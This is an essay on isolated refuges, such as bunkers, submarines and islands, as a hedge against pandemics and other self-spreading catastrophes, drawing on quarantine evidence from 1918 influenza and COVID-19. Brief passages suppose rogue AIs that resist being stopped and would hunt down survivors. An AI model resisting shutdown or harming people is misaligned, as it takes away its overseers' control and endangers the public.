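# Isolated refuges as a hedge against self-spreading catastrophes

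## What is an isolated refuge, and when would it count as a hedge?

An isolated refuge is a place meant to keep some people alive through a global catastrophe and to help recovery afterwards. The idea belongs to the study of global catastrophic risk, a small field concerned with events that could kill a large share of humanity or bring down civilisation. Researchers disagree about the threshold for such a catastrophe. *Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) collects definitions that range from millions of deaths to the deaths of a quarter of the world's population. COVID-19 meets the loosest of these but not the strict ones. Refuges are secondary to the main defences, which try to prevent a catastrophe or stop it early. A refuge is a hedge if it helps when those defences have failed.

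Baum and Adams divide pandemic refuges by how much contact they allow. A closed refuge allows no contact with the outside while the danger lasts, whereas an open refuge keeps some trade or travel and relies on quarantine and on stamping out any outbreak that gets through. A sealed mine with its own food supply would be closed, while a mining region that keeps shipping ore abroad and quarantines arriving travellers would be open. Closing a refuge protects it better, but cuts it off from supplies and prevents it from helping people outside. Because of that second loss, Baum and Adams suggest that an ordinary country or region may make a better pandemic refuge than a bunker.

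The value of isolation depends on what it has to keep out. A self-spreading threat copies itself and reaches new places without further effort by whoever released it. Contagious disease is the familiar example, but researchers worry more about engineered pathogens, which are disease-causing organisms that people have deliberately altered or built, and rogue AIs, which act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and resist being stopped.

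An earthquake strikes one region for minutes, and someone a few thousand kilometres away is safe without doing anything. Earthquakes are also limited in size. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, points out that rock breaks under pressure before it can produce a quake much above magnitude 9.6. Chile had one of about that size in 1960, and it came nowhere near a global catastrophe. Asteroid strikes and very large volcanic eruptions fall in between. Their dust can dim the sky over the whole planet, but no new dust appears after the event and the old dust gradually settles. A self-spreading threat, by contrast, need not weaken with distance. One infected traveller can start an epidemic on a remote island that is as bad for the islanders as the one the traveller left behind. Distance then helps only by making such arrivals rarer, and a refuge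 has to keep the threat out for as long as it persists outside.

### The main proposals

Much of the academic discussion goes back to two papers from 2007. In one of them, *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) argued that preventing extinction could be worth a great deal even if extinction is very unlikely, because it would protect the value of all future lives. In a passage Beckstead quotes, Matheny observed that governments had built elaborate bunkers for their leaders and planned remote vaults for crop seeds, yet he knew of no self-sufficient, remote, permanently occupied refuge for humanity at large.

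In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, the economist Hanson (2007) imagined secret, well-stocked rooms deep in a mine, with some way to watch the surface and block the entrance. Hanson assumed for the analysis that humanity needs 100 survivors living close to one another, based on genetic evidence that groups of about seventy people founded the populations of Polynesia and the New World. Matheny then treated this assumption as something like a design figure, crediting Hanson with the view that a refuge permanently housing as few as 100 people would significantly improve humanity's chances. The "refuge of 100" that later writers discuss comes from this reading.

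Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, borrowed the idea of safety barriers from engineering. Engineers expect complicated systems to fail in ways nobody foresaw, so they add independent layers of protection, each of which should be enough to stop the failure by itself. Jebari proposed underground refuges as a barrier of this kind, each holding about 150 people, with a small nuclear reactor and the means to produce food for decades. Crews would rotate every year or so, and newcomers would spend at least a few weeks in quarantine before entering.

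Jebari insists on permanent crews because of pathogens. People who rush to a shelter after an alarm could already be infected, without feeling ill, by a microbe with a long incubation period. A crew that was inside all along would not carry it. But this protection is only as good as the quarantine for new crew members, since someone who joined last month could have brought in a microbe that causes no symptoms for longer than a few weeks.

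*Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) sets the strictest standard, surface independence, which means complete isolation from the Earth's surface, whether underground, underwater or in space. Such a refuge must be isolated from both the catastrophe and desperate survivors, and it must be self-sufficient, which in practice means storing or making its own food. An underground refuge must also get rid of its waste heat, through pipes into rock or groundwater or by sitting in ice, or the people inside will overheat.

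Others have looked for existing places that nearly qualify as isolated refuges. In *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, Turchin and Green (2017) proposed nuclear submarines, which make their own oxygen and fresh water. An American Ohio-class submarine carries a crew of 155 and can stay underwater for three to six months, and they estimate that converting a retired submarine into a refuge would cost up to about a billion dollars. In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, they acknowledge that islands are only partly surface-independent, since ships and aircraft can reach them and migrating birds can bring disease. They still favor islands as refuges because there are so many, in such different conditions, that at least one is more likely to escape a given catastrophe. Both papers treat refuges as "plan B", after preventing the catastrophe.

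### When a refuge would make the difference

Many places might survive a catastrophe without changing the outcome for humanity. Beckstead describes building a refuge as a bet that a global catastrophe will occur, that the people in the refuge will survive it, and that they will then have advantages that let them help civilisation recover when people outside could not have done so alone. If any of these conditions fails, there is no distinctive case for the refuge.

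It is convenient to write the conditions as a product:

benefit = P(everyone outside dies or cannot recover) × P(refuge survives, given that) × P(recovery, given that)

Here P stands for probability, and "given that" means that each later probability covers only cases where the earlier events have happened. The benefit is how much the refuge raises humanity's chance of surviving. If the three factors were 1 in 1,000, one half and one half, the refuge would raise that chance by 1 in 4,000. If any factor is zero, the benefit is zero.

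The first factor combines Beckstead's first condition with the last part of his third. It is much smaller than the chance of a terrible pandemic, because the world outside the refuge must also be unable to recover. Beckstead uses "underkill" for milder disasters, which leave enough people, skills and resources elsewhere that nobody needs the refuge. A recent review, *Extinction of the human species*, concludes that human extinction would take events that are either historically very improbable or unprecedented, which leaves the estimate of the first factor deeply uncertain.

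Hanson's estimate of the yearly chance of an event that kills everybody changes about three-thousandfold depending only on how much he assumes people differ in their ability to withstand it. He started from the finding that the chance of a war with more than a given number of deaths falls off slowly as the number grows (roughly as the number raised to the power −0.41), and extended the curve to wars that kill nearly everyone, where there are no data. If people hardly differ, the curve gives a chance of roughly 1 in 1,000 each year. If they differ a lot, the chance is less than 1 in 3 million.

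The same assumption also determines what a refuge could do. If everyone is about equally vulnerable, a disaster strong enough to kill nearly everyone will usually kill everyone, and Hanson sees little point in preparing for the narrow range in between. A refuge could help more if vulnerability varies a lot. In Hanson's example, the yearly chance of an event that leaves fewer than 100 people alive is 1 in 500,000, and about five sixths of the extinction risk comes from events that leave some survivors but too few to carry on. A refuge could in principle protect enough people to prevent extinction in those events. It could also create the variation itself by making 100 people far harder to kill than everyone else, which is Hanson's reason for building one. Whether it would succeed falls under the second factor.

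Most of the dispute is about that middle factor, the refuge's chance of surviving a catastrophe that kills everyone else. This may be quite different from its chance of surviving a typical catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 dangerous pandemics break out over a very long period. In 99 of them, most people outside live, and the refuge keeps the disease out 95 per cent of the time. The remaining one kills everyone outside, and the refuge has a 10 per cent chance of keeping it out. The refuge's overall success rate would be about 94 per cent, but the formula should use the 10 per cent.

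Beckstead uses "overkill" for catastrophes that would destroy the refuge as well. Beckstead counts runaway AI and alien invasion among them, because a powerful hostile force would have little trouble finding and killing any survivors. Turchin and Green are less sure about AI. They suggest that a hostile AI might decide it would take too many resources to hunt down small groups in remote places that pose no immediate risk to it, though that decision could change over time. Beckstead's survey includes only two catastrophes in which a refuge might plausibly hold the only survivors, an engineered pandemic and a cobalt bomb, which is a hypothetical nuclear weapon built to spread long-lasting radiation. Beckstead is doubtful even about pandemics, partly because people who are already isolated, such as uncontacted peoples, would be so hard to infect.

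Jebari defends the middle factor differently, arguing that refuges should guard against catastrophes nobody has thought of yet, for which a general-purpose barrier is the natural precaution. Beckstead replies that most known catastrophes do too much or too little damage for a refuge to change the outcome, or work through channels such as famine, and that unknown ones probably follow the same pattern. This reply seems fair, but a pattern drawn from a dozen or so speculative scenarios is not strong evidence about the next one. Another difficulty for Jebari is that safety barriers are supposed to be independent, so that one can fail without the others failing, and it is not obvious that a refuge meets this test when a pathogen has already got past every other defence.

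The third factor is the chance that the survivors can rebuild. The submarines that Turchin and Green describe have few women aboard, so a crew could outlive everyone else and still leave no descendants. The chance also depends on what counts as recovery. Hanson would be content with a return to hunting and gathering, and suggests populating refuges with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, because 100 people cannot run an industrial economy and modern machines would soon break down. On his view, humanity would regain its present population and productivity within about 20,000 years, a short delay on a cosmic scale. Jebari wants the survivors to restart industry much sooner, using solar cells, hydroponic equipment and technical manuals. Beckstead raises the possibility that industrial society arose through a lucky combination of cultural conditions that might never recur. If so,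 a refuge that preserved some of that culture could matter even if other groups survived elsewhere, though it would not guarantee recovery.

### Saving lives and preventing extinction

People who discuss refuges often conflate the aim of saving many lives in a bad pandemic with the aim of preventing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Baum and Adams state both, as a local aim of protecting the refuge's own population and a global aim of securing the survival or recovery of civilisation. The product formula measures only the global aim.

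Saving lives and improving humanity's chances of survival can call for very different shelters. According to figures Beckstead collects, Switzerland has some 300,000 communal bunkers, with room for its entire population and food for about four and a half months. These could save lives in a war, but Jebari writes that shelters of this type would not be enough to improve humanity's chances in an existential catastrophe. He says the refuge he proposes does not aim to save as many lives as possible. He compares its cost to that of an Ohio-class submarine, about 2 billion dollars, and says it might be ten times higher. For 150 residents, this comes to between 13 million and 130 million dollars each. Spending the same money on vaccines would save far more lives.

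Beckstead accepts that refuges would probably have a high cost per life saved, but says their appeal is a low expected cost per future generation allowed to exist. That appeal therefore depends on how much one cares about people not yet born. Hanson argues that someone who counts only the people killed will see little difference between a disaster that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills 99.9 per cent, and would worry most about disasters that kill around half. But a disaster that kills everyone also prevents every later generation from existing.

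A large open refuge can serve both aims. Baum and Adams argue that any catastrophe that left China more or less unscathed would almost certainly not end civilisation, and such a refuge would also protect more than a billion people. The evidence for the two aims differs, however. Islands and other places that kept COVID-19 out for long periods spared many of their inhabitants and showed that border controls can work against a real and very infectious virus. But because the rest of the world also survived COVID-19, humanity's future never depended on those places, and their success is only indirect evidence of how a refuge would fare against a pathogen that had killed everyone else.

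## When has isolation kept a pandemic out?

Many things besides isolation can keep a place's death toll low in a pandemic, so a low toll does not show that isolation worked. Comparing places that shut themselves off with similar places that did not, during the same pandemic, gives better evidence. Two pandemics allow this on a useful scale: the influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920, which spread around the Pacific by ship, and COVID-19.

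### The South Pacific in 1918

McLeod, Baker and colleagues (2008), in *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*, searched medical databases and government archives for records of how South Pacific islands had guarded their borders. They found information for 11 of the region's 25 jurisdictions, meaning countries, territories or states that could run their own border controls. They called a maritime quarantine strict if officials monitored all passengers and crew for at least a day before letting them ashore. Four places met this definition. American Samoa required five days, and mainland Australia, Tasmania and New Caledonia had seven. Influenza came late to all four, and McLeod and colleagues collected these death rates:

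| Jurisdiction | Maritime quarantine | Influenza deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Strict, 5 days | 0 |
| Tasmania | Strict, 7 days | 0.81 |
| Mainland Australia | Strict, 7 days | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | Strict, 7 days, applied at Australian ports | Under 10 |
| New Zealand | None | 7.4 |
| Guam | None | 45 |
| Fiji | Partial | 52 |
| Nauru | None | 160 |
| Tahiti | Partial | 190 |
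| Western Samoa | None | 220 |

The eleventh jurisdiction is Tonga, for which the paper prints a rate that contradicts its own text.

The sharpest comparison is between the two Samoas, which are neighbours in the same island chain. American Samoa began its quarantine on 23 November 1918, and influenza stayed out until 1920. When it arrived, officials recorded no deaths from it in a population of about 8,000. Western Samoa had no border control, and influenza killed between 19 and 22 per cent of its people, the highest death rate of any country or territory in the pandemic. Shortages of food and medical help added to the toll. The same death rate in American Samoa would have killed 1,500 to 1,800 people.

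Australia was harder to isolate because many ships kept arriving. According to *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures* (2006), a review written to accompany World Health Organization guidance, 228 ships brought about 73,500 passengers and crew to Australian ports between October 1918 and May 1919. Influenza had broken out on 79 of these ships and made 2,795 people ill. On those ships, officials counted the quarantine period from the most recent case and took the temperature of everyone in quarantine at least daily. The review reports no direct evidence that infection spread from any ship to the shore, though some returning soldiers and ships' officers had hidden their illness. Influenza nonetheless appeared in Australia in January 1919, about three months after it reached New Zealand.

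Tasmania began its own quarantine against the mainland on 27 January 1919, after New South Wales had reported cases, and kept influenza out until August. Australia protected New Caledonia by quarantining ships before they left for the island. Influenza reached New Caledonia only in July 1921, on ships from Sydney and Wallis Island. Because New Caledonia's success depended on Australia's quarantine, the four cases count as fewer than four independent tests of isolation.

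Strict quarantine mattered because people can carry influenza before they feel ill. Symptoms usually appear one to four days after infection, so a quarantine of five to seven days outlasts the incubation period, while a health check on arrival misses anyone still in it. Fiji and Tahiti routinely released passengers who seemed well, and influenza entered both in 1918. *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA* reports that influenza also entered Cape Nome, Alaska, after a health officer ended a ship's quarantine early because the passengers had no symptoms.

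Few places escaped influenza entirely. The remote Lau and Yasawa islands of Fiji were the only part of the South Pacific that McLeod and colleagues could identify as having no reported influenza between 1918 and 1922. Quarantined places delayed its arrival, but all of them eventually caught it.

### Why the late places lost fewer people

The evidence that isolation delayed influenza is stronger than the evidence that it reduced deaths. Places that caught influenza late lost fewer people, but McLeod and colleagues could not establish why.

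Prior immunity is one possible explanation for low death rates, which varied widely even among people who lived on the same island and met the same virus. *Pathogenic Responses among Young Adults during the 1918 Influenza Pandemic* reports that 12 per cent of Chamorros on Saipan died, but only 0.4 per cent of Caroline Islanders. In New Zealand influenza killed 4.2 per cent of Māori and 0.5 per cent of Europeans. Influenza also reached Hawaii, but killed only about 0.5 per cent of the population, far less than in Samoa or Nauru, so a low death rate does not necessarily mean that a border kept the virus out. Some of the gap between Australia and New Zealand may also reflect differences in their populations, but probably not all of it, since the death rate among European New Zealanders alone was still about twice the Australian rate.

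Immunity is a weaker explanation for the two Samoas, whose people were closely related and had similar past contact with outsiders. More likely, the virus had become milder by 1920. Tasmania's chief health officer similarly noted in 1919 that the infection was less severe there than on the mainland. McLeod and colleagues treat the weakening of the virus as a possibility without good supporting data. If it did weaken, that is why American Samoa gained so much from an 18-month delay, and refuge planners cannot count on that happening again.

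Remoteness by itself protected few places. Nauru and Western Samoa were also small and far from any continent, and ships brought influenza to both. McLeod and colleagues argue that remoteness and scarce shipping cannot explain the four successes, because so few Pacific islands escaped. Very light traffic did help elsewhere. *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures* describes Madagascar, which had a single coastal steamboat connecting it with South Africa in 1918. The colony also imposed a rigorous quarantine, and it reported no influenza until April 1919, months after the nearby African coast. In the 1957 influenza pandemic, Israel's outbreak began two months later than its neighbours' because, for political reasons, people did not travel between them.

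The four successes were among a larger number of attempts. Many countries imposed maritime quarantine in 1918, and according to *Back to the Future* most of them failed, either because the virus was already inside or because infected people without symptoms got through. Britain and South Africa dismissed the measure as impractical. Some of the 14 South Pacific jurisdictions for which McLeod and colleagues found no information may also have tried it and failed. The Samoan comparison still holds, but a government trying quarantine in 1918 was much less likely to succeed than the four successes alone suggest.

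### COVID-19 in 193 jurisdictions

COVID-19 showed that some Pacific islands could still delay a pandemic's spread, even after air travel had made the 1918 record look out of date. In 2009 commercial airlines flew to every Pacific country and territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands, and *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories*, a study of that year's influenza pandemic, describes timely quarantine as unrealistic for most of them. Yet the Northern Mariana Islands, an American territory of about 47,000 people, reported COVID-19 cases from March 2020 but had no widespread transmission until October 2021. Vaccination coverage was high by then, and the territory had recorded only 14 deaths by the end of the year, as *How the Commonwealth of the Northern Mariana Islands stalled COVID-19* reports. Even Pitcairn, which has about 31 residents and can be reached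 only by sea, did not rely on distance alone. Griffiths, Walters and Casey (2024), in *COVID-19 preparedness and response in the Pitcairn Islands*, describe aggressive action by its council to delay the virus.

*Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, covering 193 sovereign jurisdictions, 48 of them islands, over 2020 and 2021. It uses excess mortality, the number of deaths above what earlier years would predict, adjusted for the ages of each population. This includes deaths missing from official COVID-19 counts. Five places explicitly followed an elimination strategy, which meant keeping community spread at zero and returning it to zero after each outbreak: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. They averaged −2.1 excess deaths per 100,000 people, slightly fewer deaths than expected.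 The other 188 averaged 166.5.

Much of that gap probably has little to do with strategy, because four of the five are rich and the average for everyone else includes southern Africa, where excess mortality reached 601.1 per 100,000. Western Europe is a fairer comparison. Its 24 countries, none of which the study counts as an elimination case, averaged 27.4, which narrows the gap to about 30 per 100,000. In a country the size of Australia, that would still be some 7,500 deaths. The choice of the five does not seem to have exaggerated the gap. Other researchers had also counted Iceland, Japan and South Korea as elimination cases, but Boyd and colleagues moved all three to the other group, even though Iceland and Japan also had negative excess mortality.

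Islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 elsewhere. Wealth does not fully explain the difference. If islands and non-islands are separately divided into thirds by income, the study's figures work out at about 35 for the richest islands and 76 for the richest non-islands. For the poorest thirds, they are about 87 for islands and 296 for non-islands.

Border closure is the obvious explanation. Boyd and colleagues counted the days each place spent at the highest level of the Oxford index of border restrictions, meaning a ban on arrivals from all regions or a total closure. Among the 39 islands that reached this level, those that spent more days there tended to have lower excess mortality. The correlation was −0.62, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Among the 120 non-islands it was −0.13, too weak to distinguish from chance. How early a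 place closed made no detectable difference. However, some of the island correlation may exist because keeping the virus out led islands to stay closed longer. An island still free of the virus has a strong reason to keep its border shut, while one with thousands of cases has little to gain from doing so.

Differences in governance may explain part of the apparent benefit of closure. Boyd and colleagues had figures on government corruption for only 19 islands. Among those islands, longer closure was associated with lower mortality. When they added corruption to the model, the estimated benefit of each extra day of closure fell by half and was no longer statistically significant, while lower corruption was associated with lower mortality.

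This result has at least two possible explanations. Honest and capable governments may keep borders shut for longer and also run better testing, hospitals and vaccination programmes. If so, those other measures may have saved many of the lives. Or good government may be what makes border closures effective. The index is based on what governments announce, so a ban that officials enforce gets the same score as one that travellers can evade with a bribe. In that case, adjusting for corruption removes part of the border closure's true effect. Boyd and colleagues suspect that both processes were at work, but nineteen islands are too few to settle the matter. Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, a review of research on which places could best withstand global catastrophes, add that more democratic island nations had fewer pandemic deaths, possibly because their people saw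 the controls as legitimate.

The study's most striking result, which concerns poor islands, deserves some suspicion. Within the poorest third, the eight islands with shorter closures averaged 152.6 excess deaths per 100,000, while the seven with longer closures averaged 12.2. But the six jurisdictions in Oceania that stayed closed longest all have an excess mortality of exactly 0.0, and six zeros and one value near 85 would produce the mean and spread reported for the seven poor islands. The zeros look like an assumption in the Global Burden of Disease project's estimates rather than a count of deaths. They may be about right, since a virus that stays out kills nobody directly, but they are weak evidence that closure worked.

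Some islands did well without total closure. The nine that never reached the top level averaged 27.5, lower than either group of islands that did. Barbados and Antigua and Barbuda both had fewer deaths than normal while sending arriving travellers to quarantine facilities or approved hotels, a policy close to an open refuge. Iceland also had fewer deaths than normal, though it never really closed to tourists from the European Union.

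### Choosing islands in advance

Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, ranked 20 island nations by how suitable they were for ensuring long-term human survival. They included only sovereign states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders, and compared them in nine domains covering location, population, resources and society. Australia came first with a score of 0.71 out of 1, followed by New Zealand with 0.68 and Iceland with 0.64, according to ScienceAlert. The other nations scored well below these three, including rich ones such as Japan and Malta. Boyd and Wilson did not explore how quickly each nation could close its borders. They also wondered whether a large island within a country, such as Tasmania or New Zealand's South Island, might be a better refuge than a whole nation.

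COVID-19 soon provided a rough test. Baum and Adams took the top ten from a 2021 update of the ranking and tabulated estimated COVID-19 deaths up to 18 January 2022. New Zealand had 1.5 deaths per 100,000 people, Australia 11, Iceland 18 and Japan 56. Sri Lanka, Cuba, Malta and Jamaica had between 84 and 155. The Bahamas had 273, and Trinidad and Tobago had 340, more than the United States at 299. The Bahamas and Trinidad and Tobago had made the top ten even though the update used data from the first nine months of the pandemic.

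This damages the ranking less than it first appears to. The three nations that Boyd and Wilson rated far above the rest did well, and a place in the top ten meant little in a field of about 20. The ranking was also meant to measure more than the ability to keep a virus out, since a refuge for humanity needs the resources to keep going afterwards. The test does show that being an island with no land border was far from enough to keep the virus out.

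Another weakness in the case for Australia and New Zealand is that it comes largely from one circle of researchers. Michael Baker and Nick Wilson worked on both the 1918 study and the 193-jurisdiction study, and Wilson and Matt Boyd made the ranking. Jehn and colleagues, who include Boyd, raise this problem. Australia is the country most often described as resilient in the literature they reviewed, but many of the papers come from a small group that focuses on Australia and New Zealand, and other countries might look just as good if anyone had studied them.

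### Does a refuge have to be an island?

Isolation nearly kept influenza out of some places in 1918. Quarantine in African ports such as those of Liberia, Gabon and what is now Ghana may have delayed the disease by some weeks, but it then came overland. Officials in Tumu, a town on Ghana's northern border, tried to close the roads but soon gave up, concluding that "a handful of constables could not stop the epidemic". *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures* reports that police checkpoints and interruptions to road and rail traffic in Canada and Australia did not stop influenza from crossing between provinces or states, and did not appear to slow it. Ship quarantine had apparently kept influenza out of New South Wales until soldiers brought it by train from Melbourne.

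In the COVID-19 pandemic, by contrast, Western Australia had few cases through mid-January 2022, even though it covers the western third of a continent and has a land border with the rest of it. By 18 January 2022 it had recorded 49 cases per 100,000 people, according to Baum and Adams, against 8,011 in New South Wales. It had about 1,300 cases and nine deaths in a population of 2.7 million. Tasmania, which is an island, had 40 times as many cases per person by the same date, mainly because the rest of Australia had relaxed its borders in December 2021 and Western Australia had not. Western Australia is only a partial exception to the rule about islands, because Perth is by some counts the most remote large city in the world and the state had strong quarantine and biosecurity policies long before the pandemic.

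China is a better counterexample. The pandemic began there, and it has 14 neighbours and the longest land border of any country, at 22,457 kilometres. Its official death rate by January 2022 was 0.39 per 100,000. Outside observers have doubted the official count, but Baum and Adams think any under-reporting would not change the overall picture. Excess-mortality estimates support their view. Boyd and colleagues report an average of −2.2 for East Asia, which in their grouping consists of China and Taiwan.

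China did not keep the virus out completely. After two people brought it from Myanmar, crossing the border without documents, the authorities tested more than 280,000 local residents. China stood out for its willingness to stamp out each outbreak with mass testing, digital tracking and lockdowns of whole cities. Arriving travellers spent 14 days in a quarantine facility and seven in quarantine at home, and were then monitored for another seven. Baum and Adams attribute part of the success to an authoritarian government that could impose such restrictions and to a collectivist culture, so other countries could not simply copy it.

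Other places with land borders also did well for long periods. Landlocked Mongolia closed its borders for 406 days and had negative excess mortality for 2020 and 2021 combined. In Canada, where provincial checkpoints had failed in 1918, the Atlantic provinces went for long stretches without community cases. Testing and contact tracing are an obvious reason for the change, since officials in 1918 could not find infected people who felt well. But success against the early strains of COVID-19 may not carry over to an influenza pandemic, because one influenza case leads to the next in two to four days, which leaves tracers very little time.

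The early success of isolation did not carry over fully to later strains of COVID-19. The much more infectious Omicron variant was spreading in Western Australia shortly before the state ended its refuge policy on 2 March 2022. By April, China was holding Shanghai under a lockdown so strict that residents ran short of food. Baum and Adams had concluded from the first two years that open refuges were viable. In a postscript, they wrote that refuges, except perhaps closed ones, might not be viable against a pathogen as infectious as Omicron.

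## How does infection get into isolated places?

Australia and New Zealand were among the most successful cases of isolation against COVID-19, yet the virus got through their border quarantine at least 32 times in about 14 months. Each of these events was a leak, in which a threat gets past a barrier meant to stop it. Travellers who are still incubating an infection can carry it in, as can quarantine workers, ship and air crews, people who evade the rules, and wild animals. Infection can also leak through shared air in a building, or already be inside when a place closes.

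### Thirty-two leaks from border quarantine

The count comes from *Failures of quarantine systems for preventing COVID-19 outbreaks* (Grout, Katar and colleagues, 2021), which is based on a search of government websites in both countries for incidents up to 15 June 2021. At the time, returning travellers spent 14 days in quarantine, mostly in city hotels, and took tests during their stay. Grout and colleagues counted a failure whenever a border or health worker caught the virus, or someone in the community caught it through a link to the quarantine system. They left out infections between travellers inside a facility.

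| | Australia | New Zealand | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 22 | 10 | 32 |
| Travellers in quarantine | 499,223 | 145,759 | 644,982 |
| Infected travellers | 4,251 | 955 | 5,206 |
| Failures per 100,000 travellers | 4.4 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| Failures per 1,000 infected travellers | 5.2 | 10.5 | 6.1 |

New Zealand's quarantine failure rate per infected traveller was twice Australia's, but with so few failures the true ratio could be from 1 to about 4. New Zealand may have run its quarantine less well, or it may have tested border workers for longer and so found more leaks. Both countries probably missed some. Early genetic evidence from New Zealand indicated that only 19 per cent of the virus's introductions led to more than one further case, so many leaks would have died out unnoticed.

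The harm was very uneven. One Australian failure started the second wave in the state of Victoria, which killed more than 800 people. New Zealand's worst failure led to three deaths and a lockdown. Nine of the 32 failures had links to lockdowns, and most of the others did little harm. The average was one death for every 803 travellers, but Grout and colleagues warn against using it to predict future failures, because nearly all the deaths came from one event. A refuge would face the same problem more severely, since a single uncontained leak could end it.

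### Workers, crews and rule-breakers

Zachreson, Shearer and colleagues (2022), who had access to detailed reports from state health departments, found in *COVID-19 in low-tolerance border quarantine systems* that workers accounted for about half of Australia's known quarantine leaks and travellers for the other half. A guard or cleaner meets infected people repeatedly and then goes home. Grout and colleagues suggest that overwork makes mistakes with protective equipment more likely, and some Australian states banned quarantine staff from holding second jobs. Hospital staff can spread infection in the same way, because quarantine facilities send their sick to hospitals.

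Crews are harder to deal with than travellers because planes and ships must keep moving. In *Opening up safely*, Lokuge, D'Onise and colleagues (2022) examined all 30 outbreaks and clusters that Australia reported between November 2020 and June 2021, a period with no continuing community spread. Genetic sequencing linked 29 of them to leaks from quarantine facilities. The other began with a limousine driver who carried international air crew and probably caught the virus from them. New Zealand had vaccinated all its quarantine workers by June 2021, but more than 1,600 other frontline border workers, such as port workers and air crew, were unvaccinated at the end of that month. An island that stops admitting travellers but still imports goods can still be infected through crews.

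Rule-breaking is harder to measure. Grout and colleagues describe it as relatively common in New Zealand's quarantine facilities, and nobody faced prosecution for it in 2020. It is unclear how many leaks it caused. The undocumented border crossing from Myanmar into China and the soldiers who hid their influenza in 1918 show that a few people can defeat a system that most people obey.

Leaks also take time to find. For the 17 Australian outbreaks and clusters with usable dates, Lokuge and colleagues calculated an average delay of 4.9 days between the first case and detection, and three went unnoticed for more than a week. Officials found most of the 30 because someone in the community felt ill and took a test, when about 2 per cent of a state's population was being tested each week. In 13 of them, public reports never established how the virus passed from the infected traveller to the first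 person in the outbreak. All but one of the 30 were detected in a big city. The exception was detected in a remote mine in the Northern Territory, which is a minor problem for proposals to put refuges in mines.

### Shared air

Fourteen days of hotel quarantine is long enough for most travellers who arrive infected to develop symptoms, test positive or recover. It does not help with a traveller who catches the virus in the hotel near the end of the stay, because that person's incubation period has only just begun.

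Adam, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of within-hotel transmission of SARS-CoV-2*, looked for guests who caught the virus inside Hong Kong's quarantine hotels between May 2020 and January 2022. These cases are easy to miss because officials normally assume that a guest who tests positive was infected abroad. The researchers therefore compared virus genomes from guests who had stayed in separate rooms of the same hotel at the same time. If two guests from different countries had arrived days apart and carried nearly identical viruses, one had probably infected the other. They found seven such clusters, five of which nobody had recognised at the time. After adding cases that health officials had already reported, they estimated that 8 to 11 of every 1,000 infected hotel guests had caught the virus in the hotel. They had usable genomes for only 280 of the 720 guests whose stays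 overlapped, so they may have missed some clusters, but the cases with genomes may also have been more likely than average to be hotel infections.

Most of these infections stayed inside the quarantine system. One escaped through a traveller from Nepal, who arrived four days after an infected family and stayed in the same hotel. The traveller tested negative on day 13, left after day 14, then fell ill and infected three relatives, which probably started Hong Kong's fourth wave. Other hotel infections set off the fifth wave, which had more than 1.1 million cases and over 9,000 deaths.

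Investigators in Hong Kong suspected that air passed between rooms when doors opened for meals and tests, that open windows could push air into the corridor, and that guests breathed out more when they exercised. In Australia, a family caught the virus from a traveller in the room opposite. In Victoria, officials linked 22 infections to the use of a nebuliser (a device that turns liquid medicine into a fine mist) in a quarantine hotel. Hong Kong lengthened its quarantine to as much as 21 days, but a longer stay alone cannot solve the problem because it also gives guests more time to infect one another.

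### Howard Springs

Howard Springs, a quarantine facility in a former workers' camp near Darwin, Australia, held 7,105 people between October 2020 and May 2021, including 205 with confirmed COVID-19. Curtis, Trewin and colleagues (2022) report in *Electronic monitoring of doffing using video surveillance to minimise error rate* that there was no known spread of the virus from them to staff or the community.

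The site differed from a hotel in two main ways. It was outdoors, so residents did not share corridors or ventilation, and Grout and colleagues recommend similar separate units in rural places as a model. The second difference was that an emergency medical team ran it and tried to catch small mistakes before they caused harm. Staff worked in pairs and trained together every day. Cameras filmed them taking off protective equipment, which is when people often contaminate themselves, and a security officer reviewed part of the footage daily. In 235 hours of reviewed film, the officer and the clinical leaders found 364 errors. The most common was poor hand cleaning, and none of the errors was serious enough to compromise the protective equipment. The error rate fell from 24 per 1,000 minutes in February 2021 to 7 in March and April. Contract cleaners, the only group outside the medical team's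 authority until early April, made three quarters of the errors.

This is a good reason to copy Howard Springs, but its record of zero leaks is weaker evidence than it looks. At the average Australian rate of 5.2 leaks per 1,000 infected travellers, its 205 cases would have produced about one leak. If leaks happen independently, an average facility would have had none about a third of the time. That chance would fall below 5 per cent only with nearly 600 infected residents.

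### A more infectious virus

Most of the leaks in Grout and colleagues' count came before the Delta variant had spread widely. To estimate how Delta would change the risk, Zachreson and colleagues built a computer model of a facility with 100 travellers in family-sized groups of four and 20 staff. Travellers stayed at least 14 days, with tests on days 3 and 12, and staff took a test each working day. They measured risk as the total number of people whom escaped cases would infect in an unprotected community.

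They assumed that, without control measures, each person infected with the original virus would infect three others on average, and each person infected with Delta about six. Doubling this number roughly tripled the risk from unvaccinated travellers, because more people become infected inside the facility and each person who leaves infected goes on to infect twice as many others. A vaccine given to everyone in quarantine would have had to block more than 60 per cent of transmission to bring the risk back to its earlier level.

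The model gave about twice as many detectable leaks per traveller as Australia recorded, so its comparisons between variants are more useful than its absolute numbers. Its results also depended heavily on good infection control. When Zachreson and colleagues let the virus pass ten times more easily between groups of travellers and among staff, the risk from the most infectious variants rose to as much as 100 times the baseline if vaccines worked poorly. Real events fitted the general picture, with Delta spreading continuously in Australia from June 2021 and in New Zealand from August.

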